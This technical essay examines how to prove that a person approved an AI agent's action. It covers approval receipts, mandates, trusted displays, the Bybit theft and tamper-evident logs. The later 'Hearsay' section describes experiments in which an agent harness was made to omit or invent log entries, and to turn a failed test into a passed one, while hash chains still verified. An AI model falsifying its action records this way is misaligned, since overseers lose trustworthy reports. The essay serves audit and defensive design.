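After accepting the approval, the system issues a receipt that contains the signatures and a note that the approval has been used. Suppose the company also runs a backup payment system with the same web address but its own memory. If the approval reaches both systems, neither has a record of its use, so each pays and issues a receipt. An auditor who has only one receipt finds nothing wrong with it, because it contains no information about what the other system did. To rule out a second payment, the auditor must check every system that could have accepted the approval, or establish that they all share one memory. Schrock claims one-time use only for systems that share a memory.

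He reports a formal proof made with Tamarin, a program that checks simplified models of security protocols. In the model, one approval leads to at most one execution. When the modellers deliberately left out the step that uses up the approval, Tamarin found a sequence in which someone replays the same receipt. The proof assumes perfect signatures and does not cover what happens at the bank.

Even when everything else works, a payment system may lose its connection to the bank after it has used up the approval and sent the instruction, but before it gets a reply. The bank may then pay twice if the system resends the instruction, or never pay if it doesn't. Schrock requires software to report such a case as indeterminate and not to retry blindly, so somebody has to find out what the bank did. The auditor also needs the bank's records to know whether the money moved.

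### The drafts and their disclaimers

No standards body has adopted Schrock's format. Iman Schrock wrote it at EMILIA Protocol, Inc., whose protocol it describes, and the IETF lists it as an individual draft. The "Standards Track" label on its first page is the status Schrock intends for it. The latest revision, number 12, dates from August 2026. Schrock acknowledges that some parts have had little testing. In July, a Rust verifier written by someone else passed 164 test cases, but for an earlier version. The procedure for checking an approval before payment has only one implementation, and its 27 test cases come from the same code repository.

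Other designs bind approvals to actions in similar ways:

- Yossif's PSEA token contains a digest of the action and a counter that must keep rising, so that a verifier can reject a replay. Suitable phones and smartcards can produce it, but an ordinary WebAuthn security key can't, because it signs only its own fixed format.
- HARP Protocol's format covers actions such as an AI agent's plans, code changes and commands. A program on the agent's side recomputes the digest before it lets the action run. An approval may be valid once, until a set time or for a session, so an auditor must check which.
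- HAPS, from the biometrics company iProov, is an experimental framework for verifying that a human approved a specific action before an agent carries it out. According to Gadgets Magazine's *iProov publishes HAPS framework for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026), the release includes test vectors and a partial implementation.

Schrock writes that checking a receipt offline does not establish that the approver understood the action, or that the action was legal, safe or carried out. The receipt would be just as valid if the payment broke sanctions law or the recipient were a fraudster. Yossif does not claim to prove what a compromised screen displayed. HARP Protocol sets no requirements for the screen on which people review actions, and leaves issuing and revoking keys to whoever runs the system.

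A valid receipt also doesn't show that the payment required the approval. Schrock distinguishes three ways to deploy his format. In the strongest, the payment system itself checks the approval and blocks the payment without it. In the middle one, separate software between the agent and the credentials it needs checks the approval, but an operator who controls that software can bypass it. In the weakest, payments go through regardless and the receipts are only for audit, so the $2.4 million transfer would go out even if a controller refused it.

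The signature on the controller's approval could be equally valid in all three classes. Schrock therefore requires every implementation to declare its class in the receipt, although his own reference implementation doesn't do this yet. The declaration would still be the company's own claim, so the auditor should test the payment system by sending it a request without an approval.

### Approval and authorization

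Schrock calls a receipt "evidence, not authorization". An approval is something a person does, while an authorization is a decision to permit the action, made by whatever has the power to do so. In the example, the company might suspend all payments to the supplier at 17:24:50, ten seconds after the controller signs. The approval would still be genuine, but the payment would no longer be permitted. Schrock therefore requires the verifier to evaluate the current policy again just before the payment.

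Many online services handle authorization with OAuth, a framework for giving software limited access to an account. An authorization server checks a request against its policy and issues an access token, which the agent presents to the payment system. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply this to agents. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft under the name AIMS, but it is not yet a standard.

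Software that runs an agent often pauses to ask the user something like "Run this tool?" Kasselman and colleagues wrote in the July 2026 text, before the working group took it over, that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The text requires the software to tie each confirmation to a grant from the authorization server. Otherwise, the payment system would have no evidence that a person had clicked except a claim from the agent's side.

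One existing protocol lets the agent ask the server to contact the user, for example with a phone notification. The user can then respond without giving the agent their login details. Lombardo, a co-author of the draft, explains in *Assembly Required* that this protocol fits poorly when the need for approval arises partway through a task. In a newer proposal, the payment system issues a signed challenge for the specific operation. The authorization server then obtains an approval and issues a token for that transaction only.

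An access token is not evidence that a person approved an action. Kasselman and colleagues also describe how an agent can obtain a token on its own behalf, without a user. An auditor who finds a valid token for the $2.4 million transfer knows that the server permitted some level of access, but still has to find out whether the server asked the controller for approval.

### Permission given in advance

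A person can also sign before anyone knows what the action will be. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles purchases by AI agents. Google started it, and it is now moving through working groups of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. FARIGATE, a tool for checking agents' payments, implements version 0.2. In AP2, a signed permission is called a mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a linked payment mandate covers the payment.

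In the "human present" case, the user is there to approve the final basket. Before that, the merchant signs the terms of sale. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires the checkout mandate to contain those terms and the merchant's signature. If someone later changes the price, the signatures no longer match.

In the "human not present" case, the user signs open mandates and leaves. According to Eco, a payments vendor, these contain constraints, such as acceptable merchants and items, instead of a finished basket. The agent later fills a basket, the merchant signs it, and the agent picks an open mandate whose constraints fit. AP2 requires the shopping agent not to use the same permission twice. Both cases leave signed mandates that the parties can use as evidence in a dispute, so an auditor has to check whether the user signed a basket or a set of constraints.

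Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes mandates for any tool that an agent uses. A mandate consists of grants. Each grant specifies a tool, limits on its inputs, an optional quota and one of three settings: "auto", "confirm" or "forbid". A program that uses no language model then compares every action with the mandate:

- If the action fits an "auto" grant, the program lets it run.
- If the action fits a "confirm" grant, the program holds it until a person responds.
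- Otherwise, the program blocks it.

Suppose that on 1 November the controller signs an "auto" grant for wires of up to $100,000 each to a list of approved suppliers, with a quota of $2.4 million for the month. The company's rule about asking a person applies only above $100,000, so the agent can send 24 such wires without asking:

24 × $100,000 = $2,400,000

The program blocks the 25th wire. The total is the same as in the single transfer, and every wire traces to the controller's valid signature, but the controller has seen none of them. Racioppi is still building the system and reports no test results. He accepts that a permitted action may still be a bad idea, and writes that the constraints limit "authority, not judgment".

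If the agent sends one of these wires on 20 November, the controller participated in it only by signing the mandate, which set the rule for such payments. On 1 November the controller could assess the list of suppliers, the limit per wire and the monthly total, but could not assess an invoice that arrived on 19 November or know that a fraudster would take over a supplier's bank account the day before. An accurate audit report would state that the controller authorized a class of payments that included this one, but not that the controller approved this payment.

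A controller who spends an hour choosing suppliers and limits before signing a mandate in advance may exercise more judgment than one who taps through 24 requests. The less the mandate leaves open, the more the signature shows about a particular payment. A mandate for one supplier, one amount and one date is almost an approval of the payment itself, while a mandate for any purchase that helps the business leaves nearly every decision to the agent.

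The controller could also have revoked the mandate at any time before 20 November. Leaving it in force was plausibly a continuing form of participation if the controller read a daily list of the wires and decided to let them continue. But a decision not to revoke leaves no signature, and the record would be the same if the controller had been on holiday and read nothing. The auditor would need separate evidence that the controller received the list and read it.

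The agent may also have changed since the signature. In Nelson's draft, the user signs a digest of the operator's instructions to the agent and a commitment to the state of the AI model. If the company replaced the model on 15 November, the auditor could see that the controller had authorized a different model from the one that sent the wire.

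## Whether the approver saw what was signed

Suppose the controller's phone signed an order to pay $2.4 million to an account ending in 9902, while the screen showed the supplier's usual account, ending in 4417. The signature would be valid and cover the exact payment that went out. An auditor would conclude that the controller had approved a payment to 9902, although the controller had never seen that number.

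### "What you see is what you sign"

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the missing property "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) in 1998. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, they were describing principles for secure and legally binding signatures in pan-European projects. *What is WYSIWYS?*, from Cryptomathic, the company Landrock founded, defines the property as the ability to demonstrate that the text on the signatory's screen is authentic and that the signatory can sign it only if nobody has tampered with it.

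Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues objected in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (2005) that the phrase "what you see is what you sign" is "intrinsically wrong", because nobody sees what they sign. The signature covers a string of bits, and the signer sees only how software displays them. For example, the number 164 stands for the euro sign in one common text encoding and for a generic currency symbol in an older one. Two computers can therefore show different text for the same file, and the signature will verify on both.

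Lioy and colleagues proposed a condition that takes this into account. Let F_S be everything the signer's computer does to turn the document into an image on the screen, and F_V the same for the verifier's computer. The two results must have the same meaning:

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

This must hold for every verifier, on any system, at any time after the signing. The two images need not look identical. A blurry faxed order is still valid as long as the recipient can read all of it. The signer's display software and signing device must also receive the same bits, or the signer will read one document and sign another.

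What the approver saw can differ from what a later reader sees, even if no one acted dishonestly. Suppose a payment order is a spreadsheet that contains a price of €2,000,000 and a formula that converts it to dollars at the current exchange rate. When the controller signs, a euro costs $1.20 and the screen shows $2,400,000. An auditor who opens the file a year later, when a euro costs $1.10, sees $2,200,000. The signature still verifies because it covers the formula, not the result.

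Alsaid and Mitchell's *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures* discusses deliberate attempts to change what a signed document displays, for example by giving a signer a document with an embedded program that later changes the text. It also describes earlier work in which replacing a font gave the same document different meanings on different computers. One remedy is to sign only plain text, but this excludes most business documents. Another is to sign a picture of the document, which takes more space and is harder to work with. Alsaid and Mitchell propose that the signing program request a version without content that can change from the application that created the document, and sign that version, which would require every application to support such requests.

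A payment order in Schrock's format avoids much of the problem, since it is a short list of named values with no formulas. But software still has to display those values, and all of these remedies depend on it doing so accurately. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, argued that it is extremely hard to tell whether a general-purpose computer is intact, so signing on one is untrustworthy in principle. Tampering might make someone liable for a document they never saw, or give them an excuse to disown one they did see.

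### The untrusted-terminal argument

Suppose the controller has no phone or security key and approves payments on a laptop. An adversary controls the laptop and so decides what appears on its screen and what it sends to the payment server. The server cannot then tell the controller's approval from the laptop's, for the following reasons:

1. In an honest session, the server sends a request, the laptop shows it, the controller types "approve", and the laptop passes this on.
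2. Everything the server receives in that session comes from the laptop.
3. Everything the controller learns about the request also comes from the laptop. The controller adds only a decision, yes or no.
4. The laptop can therefore work out what the controller would type after deciding yes, and send it without showing the request to anyone.
5. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any rule that accepts the honest session also accepts the false one.

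A password doesn't help for long, because the controller has to type it into the laptop, which can store and reuse it. Asking the controller to make up a random number doesn't help either, because the laptop can generate one too.

*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) turned this kind of argument into a theorem. In its model, a person has perfect memory and can compare and combine messages and invent random values, but cannot do cryptography without a device. Assuming perfect memory makes the impossibility results stronger, because if such a person cannot get a message safely past the laptop, an ordinary person can't either.

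Secrets that the person and the server agreed on beforehand and use only once are an exception. Some voting schemes mail each voter a sheet with a random code next to each candidate's name. The voter types the code for the chosen candidate, and the computer can't switch the vote because it doesn't have the other codes. Basin and colleagues consider the exception marginal, since people would normally read such codes from paper, and they already count a code sheet as a trusted device in their model.

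Code sheets also suit elections better than payments. If the controller's sheet had only one code for "approve" and one for "refuse", the laptop could show the controller one payment and use the "approve" code for another. To prevent this, the sheet would need a code for every combination of recipient and amount, or the controller would have to spell out the payment in codes, which Basin and colleagues regard as unrealistic outside isolated military settings.

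Their theorem gives the exact conditions under which a person can send a server any message of their choosing, through a compromised computer, so that the server can be sure who sent it:

- Some path leads from the person to the server. It may pass through the compromised computer.
- The person can read from a trusted device or enter something into it.
- The device can both receive and send information.

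One of their examples uses a device with a small screen and no buttons. The device and the server share a secret key. Applied to the payment, it works like this:

1. The controller types the order into the laptop: $2.4 million to the account ending in 4417.
2. The laptop passes the order to the device.
3. The device displays the order and a code, which it computes by hashing the order together with the secret key.
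4. The controller checks the order on the device's screen and types the code into the laptop.
5. The laptop sends the order and the code to the server, which recomputes the code.

If the laptop changes the account to 9902 before step 2, the controller sees 9902 on the device and does not type the code. If it makes the change after step 4, the code doesn't match the order. The laptop can still read everything, but it cannot alter the payment unnoticed. Basin and colleagues used Tamarin to verify that the protocol has this property.

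The protocol provides proof to the server's operator but not to an outside auditor, because the server holds the same secret key and its operator could compute the code without the controller. A device that signs with its own private key removes this problem. The proof also depends on the model's assumption that the controller makes the comparison in step 4. The device does not protect a controller who copies the code without reading the order.

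*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to the approval of AI agents' actions and proves that a trusted device is necessary but not sufficient.

### What the device needs

Suppose first that the device has a button but no screen. The laptop shows a payment of $24 but sends the device an order for $2.4 million. The controller presses the button, and the device signs the larger payment. The press shows only that the person agreed to something. To connect the press to a particular payment, the device needs a trusted display, which is a screen whose content can't be falsified by the software requesting approval. A device with a trusted keypad doesn't need one if the person types in the amount and account number, but few people would do this for every approval.

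If the laptop can press the device's button by sending it a command, the device's trusted display may show the right payment when no one is there to see it. The device therefore needs an input that software cannot simulate, such as a physical button or fingerprint sensor connected directly to the protected chip.

Finally, the key must be impossible to export, and the device must attest to this when it creates the key. Otherwise, someone could copy the key to another machine, as the controller copied one to the agent's machine, and a program there could sign without using the screen or the button.

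Common devices meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Device | Display | Input | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key without a screen | None, so the person relies on the computer's screen | A touch that the computer's software cannot produce | Many models attest to keys that they never release |
| Phone app | Trustworthy only while the phone's operating system and the app are intact | A fingerprint sensor is hard to simulate, but other software may be able to simulate a tap | Phones can attest to protected keys, but many approval apps don't use this |
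| Hardware wallet with a screen | Its own screen, separate from the computer | Its own buttons or touchscreen | Often exportable through a recovery phrase, though some models can also create attested keys that are not |

A security key has no display, so its signature cannot show that the person saw the payment they approved. A WebAuthn authenticator signs the challenge without displaying it, and the user sees whatever the web page shows (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026, *Approve What, Exactly?*). The presence and verification flags don't solve this because they cover only the person, not the page's contents. Smartcards had the same weakness in the 1990s. In *Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments*, Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang (1999) tried to compensate with a separate verification server, a substitution table and a one-time pad,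 which is a secret key used for a single message.

A phone has a good screen, but ordinary software controls it. When the controller touches the fingerprint sensor, the protected hardware can confirm that the finger matched but not what the screen was showing. In a prototype app by Breckenridge and colleagues, the company's server therefore requests a new report with every approval, signed by Google, that the phone is running an unmodified version of Android and the genuine app. The phone measures its system only at startup, so an attacker who took control afterwards could go undetected until the next restart. Apple offers no equivalent report, so the iPhone version relies on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the operating system.

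Hardware wallets are small devices that people use mainly to protect cryptocurrency. The laptop cannot draw on the wallet's screen, so the controller can rely on the screen even if the laptop is compromised. Many wallets let the owner write down a recovery phrase and restore the key on another device. This helps people who are afraid of losing their savings, but it means the auditor can't rule out a second copy of the key. Ledger wallets can create attested keys that nobody can export, but none of the apps Ledger ships uses this feature, so Breckenridge and colleagues had to write their own.

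Even with the best display, the controller has to know the right account number to notice that 9902 is wrong. If the controller looks it up in an invoice on the compromised laptop, the laptop may show 9902 there too. The controller needs a source that the laptop can't change, such as a printed contract or a call to a known number at the supplier.

### Android Protected Confirmation

Google tried to give ordinary phones a trusted display. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes a feature for supported phones running Android 9 or later. The feature draws the confirmation screen from inside the trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the phone. It is meant to work even if an attacker controls the kernel, the core of the operating system. Android's requirements allow manufacturers to offer the feature only if they can guarantee that the kernel cannot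 change the screen or imitate the user's response while the confirmation is showing.

To send money, an app supplies a short text such as "Ashlyn, send $500 to Jordan?" The isolated software displays the text. If the user accepts, the phone signs a message that contains the displayed text and any extra data from the app. The phone will use the signing key only for a message that the user has confirmed in this way.

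The server that receives the signature has to check four things, according to Android's instructions for developers:

- The signature is valid, and the key's attestation leads back to a trusted certificate.
- The attestation includes the flag for the special restriction. Without it, an app could have signed the text with an ordinary key and shown the user nothing.
- The extra data belongs to a new request, so that nobody can reuse an old confirmation.
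- The displayed text describes the action that the server is about to carry out.

The last check is easy to get wrong because an app could display "$500 to Jordan" and put an order for $5,000 in the extra data, and the signature would cover both. The instructions therefore warn that the user confirmed only the displayed text, and that the server must never assume the extra data matches it.

According to Android's *ConfirmationPrompt*, a user's acceptance is strong evidence that they saw the text. The hardware supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the phone displayed the text and someone then pressed the button, because a user who pressed it without reading would produce the same signature. An auditor can still learn much more from this than from a security key.

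Few apps used the feature. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of a note in Android's source code, explains the decision to withdraw it. Each manufacturer had to write and maintain its own display software for the trusted environment, because phones differed too much for a shared version. Developers had little reason to support a feature that many phones lacked, especially since Android also offers keys that require a fingerprint or PIN. The note describes these keys as less secure than the trusted screen but more widespread.

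A later change, OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid that edit, describing it as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". In 2026, Breckenridge and colleagues still described the feature as deprecated, and urged mobile operating system companies to supply a confirmation screen drawn by the trusted execution environment. A company that wants such a screen today can't safely assume that its employees' phones have one.

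### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost a very large sum on 21 February 2025 through signatures that were all genuine. It kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a cold wallet, a store of funds whose signing keys are normally kept offline. A smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, released the funds only if several authorized people signed.

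At about 12:30 UTC, Bybit detected unauthorized activity during a scheduled transfer from this wallet to one it used for everyday business. The company's statement, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Bybit Incident Update* (2025), put the loss at more than 400,000 ether and staked ether, worth over $1.5 billion. Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025) gave a slightly lower figure the same day.

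According to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, at least three people had to sign. The last was Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarizes a livestream he gave about two hours after the theft. He said that all the signers had seen the correct address and transaction data in the web interface of Safe{Wallet}, the service they used to review transfers, and that the site's URL was genuine. NCC Group explains that they actually signed a request that handed control of the wallet to the attackers.

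Zhou had an obvious interest in blaming what the screen showed rather than the signers. But NCC Group, drawing on Bybit's forensic investigation, also concluded that the signers were reviewing what looked like a routine internal transfer.

The signatures were valid because authorized signers had used their own keys to sign the exact data that the smart contract received. The contract had no information about what their screens had shown. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* stresses that the attackers exploited no flaw in the contract. An auditor with only the signatures could correctly conclude that the required people had signed this exact transaction, but would be wrong to assume that they had seen it.

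Requiring several signatures protects a company against one careless or dishonest signer if the others have a separate chance to notice the problem. At Bybit, everyone reviewed the transaction through the same interface, so a fourth signer using it would have added another valid signature but very little protection. A signer who decoded the transaction with independent software on a different machine might have stopped the transfer.

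### Accurate displays that people cannot interpret

A trusted display would not have been enough if it had shown the signers only raw data. Suppose the controller is asked to approve a payment in a digital dollar currency, and the hardware wallet accurately displays the amount as "22ecb25c000". This is 2,400,000,000,000 in hexadecimal (base-16) notation, and the currency counts in millionths of a dollar. The controller has seen the correct amount but cannot tell that it is $2.4 million.

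Cryptocurrency users often face this problem. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) reports two preliminary studies of how people read wallet requests. In the first, the researchers found misunderstandings and misplaced confidence when users interpreted raw signing data. The second used simulated signing scenarios to study how users perceived plain-language explanations and risk warnings. The researchers argue that popular wallets give too few warnings and don't explain what a transaction is for, leaving users open to "blind signing", or approving a request whose effect they can't see.

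Somebody therefore has to translate the data, and the agent is the most convenient choice because it already has the reason for the payment and can quickly write a clear summary. But if the agent is mistaken or compromised, its summary may contain the same error that the approval was supposed to catch, and the controller would be approving the agent's description rather than the payment.

Schrock's draft requires the approver's device to generate the readable text from the exact Action Object, not from a separate description. The device can do this with a simple template, such as "Pay [amount] to [recipient]", filled in from the signed fields. If the Action Object contains the account number only as a digest, the device also needs the number itself and the random data used to make the digest, so that it can show the number and check it against the digest. Kodathala and colleagues tested a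 similar design with 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 98% of manipulated requests with the trusted text and 30% without it. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how often a busy controller would notice the same discrepancies.

A company can also demand evidence of which text the device prepared. In an optional part of Schrock's format, the signed data includes a digest of that text. In one version, the verifier generates the text again from the Action Object, compares the digests, and checks a separate signature from the approver's software. The check must fail if the evidence is missing, doesn't match, or comes from software the company hasn't chosen to trust. Schrock says that trusted evidence connects the text to the action, but doesn't prove that the text appeared on the screen or that the device was uncompromised.

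An accurate description of an action can still omit facts the approver needs. Suppose the controller has told an agent never to send customer data outside the company. The agent copies customer records into a budget spreadsheet, which it is allowed to do. The next day, it asks for permission to share the spreadsheet with a supplier. The screen accurately shows the file name and the recipient, and the controller approves, unaware that the file now contains customer data.

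*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this case with a display called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It reminds the person of their original instruction and shows what the pending action would do in combination with earlier ones. In the paper's study, people understood the situation better and decided faster with the ledger than with an ordinary log that contained the same evidence. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to show how large the difference was. The ledger relies on trusted software that tracks where each piece of data came from, so if that software had missed the copying of the customer records, the controller would have seen only a budget spreadsheet.

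## Tamper-evident logs: integrity, time and completeness

When the auditor examines the $2.4 million transfer months later, the controller's screen is long gone and the company's log remains. It has an entry for the agent's proposal, one for the controller's approval and one for the payment. How much these entries are worth depends on four separate properties:

- *Unaltered:* the entries are the same as when the company wrote them.
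- *Dated:* the company wrote them at the times they contain.
- *True:* they were accurate when the company wrote them.
- *Complete:* the company recorded every relevant event.

Cryptography can establish a log's integrity. With timestamps from outside the company, it can also narrow down when the company wrote an entry. Evidence that the entries are true and the log is complete has to come from other sources.

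### Timestamps and early audit logs

Anyone can edit a computer file and reset its date without leaving a mark on the disk. Haber and Stornetta therefore looked for a way to timestamp the data instead of the medium that stores it in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). A service could sign a document's digest together with the current time, without seeing the document, but a dishonest service would sign any date a customer wanted. One solution is to link customers' digests in a chain. To backdate a document to last Tuesday, the service would then have to insert it between links that Tuesday's customers already have. Haber and Stornetta aimed to make backdating and forward-dating infeasible even if the service colluded with the customer.

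Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a way to protect logs on a computer that an intruder might take over. The computer protects each entry with a code made from a secret key, hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key. A separate trusted machine has the first key and can recompute all the others. An intruder who arrives at entry 500 finds only the current key and can't use it to recover earlier ones, so the trusted machine can detect any change to entry 499. The intruder can still write false entries from entry 500 onwards.

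Newer systems have the same limit. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar promise protection only for entries logged before the attacker gained full control of the computer. Even those can be at risk briefly, while they wait in memory to reach safe storage. In one existing system the wait was close to 100 milliseconds, while the published attacks that Mishra and Sekar tried took less than 15. Mishra and Sekar cut the wait to under 10 milliseconds. They also point out that detecting a deletion doesn't bring the record back, so the auditor learns that something is missing but not what it was.

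*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) dropped the assumption that whoever runs the log starts out honest, and relied on auditors to keep challenging the logger. The logger must prove that a given entry is still there and that the current log is consistent with the one auditors saw before. With a simple hash chain, this can require going through every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach used a tree instead, and their prototype handled more than 1,750 new events or 8,000 audits per second.

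### A Merkle tree with eight entries

Suppose the log has eight entries and the controller's approval is entry 6. The software hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root:

```
                       root
             ┌──────────┴──────────┐
           h1234                 h5678
        ┌────┴────┐           ┌────┴────┐
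       h12       h34         h56       h78
      ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐       ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐
      h1  h2    h3  h4      h5  h6    h7  h8
```

If someone changes a digit in entry 6, h6 changes, and so do h56, h5678 and the root. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains that a change to any record passes up through all the levels. An auditor who has kept the 32-byte root can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log.

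To prove that the approval is in the log, the company sends the auditor entry 6 and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor then computes:

h6 = H(entry 6)

h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6)

h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)

root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the result matches the root the auditor kept, entry 6 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. The company cannot invent three other hashes that lead from an altered entry to the same root, because it would have to find two different inputs with the same digest.

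Each extra level doubles the number of entries and adds only one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes because 2³ = 8. A log of about a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

### Consistency proofs, checkpoints and witnesses

An inclusion proof connects an entry to one root. The auditor also needs to know that today's root belongs to the same log as an earlier one. Suppose the auditor received a root when the log had only six entries. That root was H(h1234 ‖ h56). The log now has eight, so the company sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the auditor computes both roots from them:

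old root = H(h1234 ‖ h56)

new root = H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78))

If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and the company has only added to the log. This is a consistency proof, which the company could not produce if it had deleted a refusal at entry 5 in the meantime.

A dishonest company could still keep two logs. Entry 5 is the treasurer's refusal in one log and the treasurer's approval of a smaller payment in the other. The company shows one log to its internal auditor and the other to its bank. Both get valid inclusion proofs, and they keep getting valid consistency proofs as long as the company extends each log separately. They will notice the problem only if they compare their checkpoints, which are signed statements of the log's size and root. Two different roots for the same log at the same size prove that the company has shown people different histories.

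A witness is an outside party that routinely makes this comparison. It keeps the last checkpoint it signed and requires a consistency proof for the next one before signing it. If the auditor and the bank both insist on the same witness's signature, the company can't show them different logs unless the witness cooperates. Requiring several witnesses makes collusion harder. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* describes a public log of digests for packages in the Go programming language. Independent checking of this kind protects the log, so developers can rely on it without trusting its operator.

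The witness doesn't need to understand the entries, so transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* treats checking the log and checking its contents as different tasks. It warns that people often do only some of the checks and consider the log verified. It also says that "Lies can also be recorded in logs", so someone who can recognise a false entry has to read the entries. For the approval log, that might be the controller, who could check each week for approvals they don't remember giving.

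Search results from the log can also be incomplete. If the auditor asks for all the controller's decisions in March, the company can return a list with a valid inclusion proof for each item but leave out the refusals. An ordinary transparency log cannot prove that a search returned every match. To rule out omissions, the auditor has to download the whole log and search the copy, or the company has to add a data structure that makes searches verifiable.

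### When the company wrote the approval

The company's software fills in each entry's time field, so an auditor needs outside checkpoints to independently limit when the entry could have been added. If a witness signs a checkpoint every hour, and the 18:00 checkpoint covers the approval but the 17:00 one doesn't, then the company added the approval to the log between 17:00 and 18:00. The company can still choose the order of the entries it adds within that hour and record any time for each.

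An hour between checkpoints is long enough to hide an important failure. For example, a fault could release the $2.4 million at 17:22, before anyone has approved it. At 17:40 an employee notices and sends the controller an approval request. The controller recognises the supplier, sees no point in objecting to money that has already gone, and touches the sensor. The company then logs the approval ahead of the payment, with a false time of 17:21, and gets its 18:00 checkpoint signed. The controller's signature is genuine and covers the right amount and account, and every log proof verifies. The controller participated, but the payment can't have depended on an approval that came eighteen minutes later.

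A witness signature at 17:30 would reveal this, because the signed checkpoint would contain the payment but no approval. The bank's record of the payment time alone would not, since 17:22 also fits the false log. In a stricter design, the payment system releases the money only after receiving proof that the approval is in the log.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines this choice for software that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool. If the software allows an action and then loses the record, the action runs without evidence. If it records a decision that never reaches the agent, the log lists an action that may never have happened. Several published designs write the record afterwards or let the action proceed when logging fails. Some current IETF drafts instead require the software to save a durable record before it gives any answer. Under that rule, the company's payments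 would stop whenever the log does, which its treasury department may find hard to accept on a busy day.

Dates from an outside source also help against a thief who backdates approvals signed with a stolen key. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes using the time when a public log accepted the record, not the time written in the record, to decide whether the key was still valid. Someone who steals the key on Wednesday can write "Monday" on an approval but can't add it to the log's entries for Monday. However, a genuine approval from Monday fails the check if it reaches the log after the owner has cancelled the key.

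### The Hearsay experiment

Most logs of AI agents' actions lack even the first of the four properties. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs as unprotected, append-only, hash-chained or signed, in ascending order. Only two of the approaches it surveys have any cryptographic protection. A higher grade doesn't make a log complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) protects its entries with a hash chain and a blockchain, much as Brömme proposes, but lists completeness as an explicit non-goal. It guarantees the integrity of recorded events, "not that all events reach the recorder".

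*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain exposes a log falsified by the software that writes it. That software is usually the harness, the program that runs an AI agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming harness, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider had computed it over the false log.

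The researchers also kept a second log, the ledger, outside the harness. It recorded every message to and from the model, every program the harness started and every file that changed. They compared the ledger with aider's log and found all 28. Anything that appeared only in the ledger was an omission, and anything that appeared only in aider's log was a fabrication.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this test was easy because they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before making 84 new runs with a different company's model. Using those rules, they detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. None of the tasks involved a person approving anything, so these figures don't show how often approval logs are wrong. The hash chain result should still apply to approvals, since a chain works the same way whatever its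 entries contain.

Reading the logs carefully was a poor substitute for the ledger. Twenty people checked 115 altered logs and their 115 originals for tampering, with three people reading each log. By majority vote, they correctly flagged 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. Among the AI models that did not wrongly flag large numbers of originals, the best flagged 49% of the altered logs.

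Logs can also lose events when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the rejected reply nor the prompt. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, the log looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

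The ledger also has weaknesses. When the researchers made a harness give the model false information as well, by changing a failed software test to a passed one, the ledger recorded the false result as part of the conversation. They caught it only because the ledger had separately recorded how the test program ended. Someone who controls both logs could rewrite both. To check their own records, the researchers obtained the AI provider's copies of 708 exchanges and found them identical to the ledger.

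### Why a log cannot confirm its own completeness

A stronger seal would not have changed the result, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) shows in a short proof. In its model, the company under audit writes and signs its own records. It may omit actions but never invents them. Independent parties, such as another team that runs the email gateway, accurately record whatever passes through their systems, and the company can't alter those records.

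An auditor applies a rule that reads the available records and returns one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Now take two possible histories that leave exactly the same records, where the claim is true in one and false in the other:

1. The rule reads only the records, so it gives the same verdict for both histories.
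2. "Supported" would be wrong for the history in which the claim is false.
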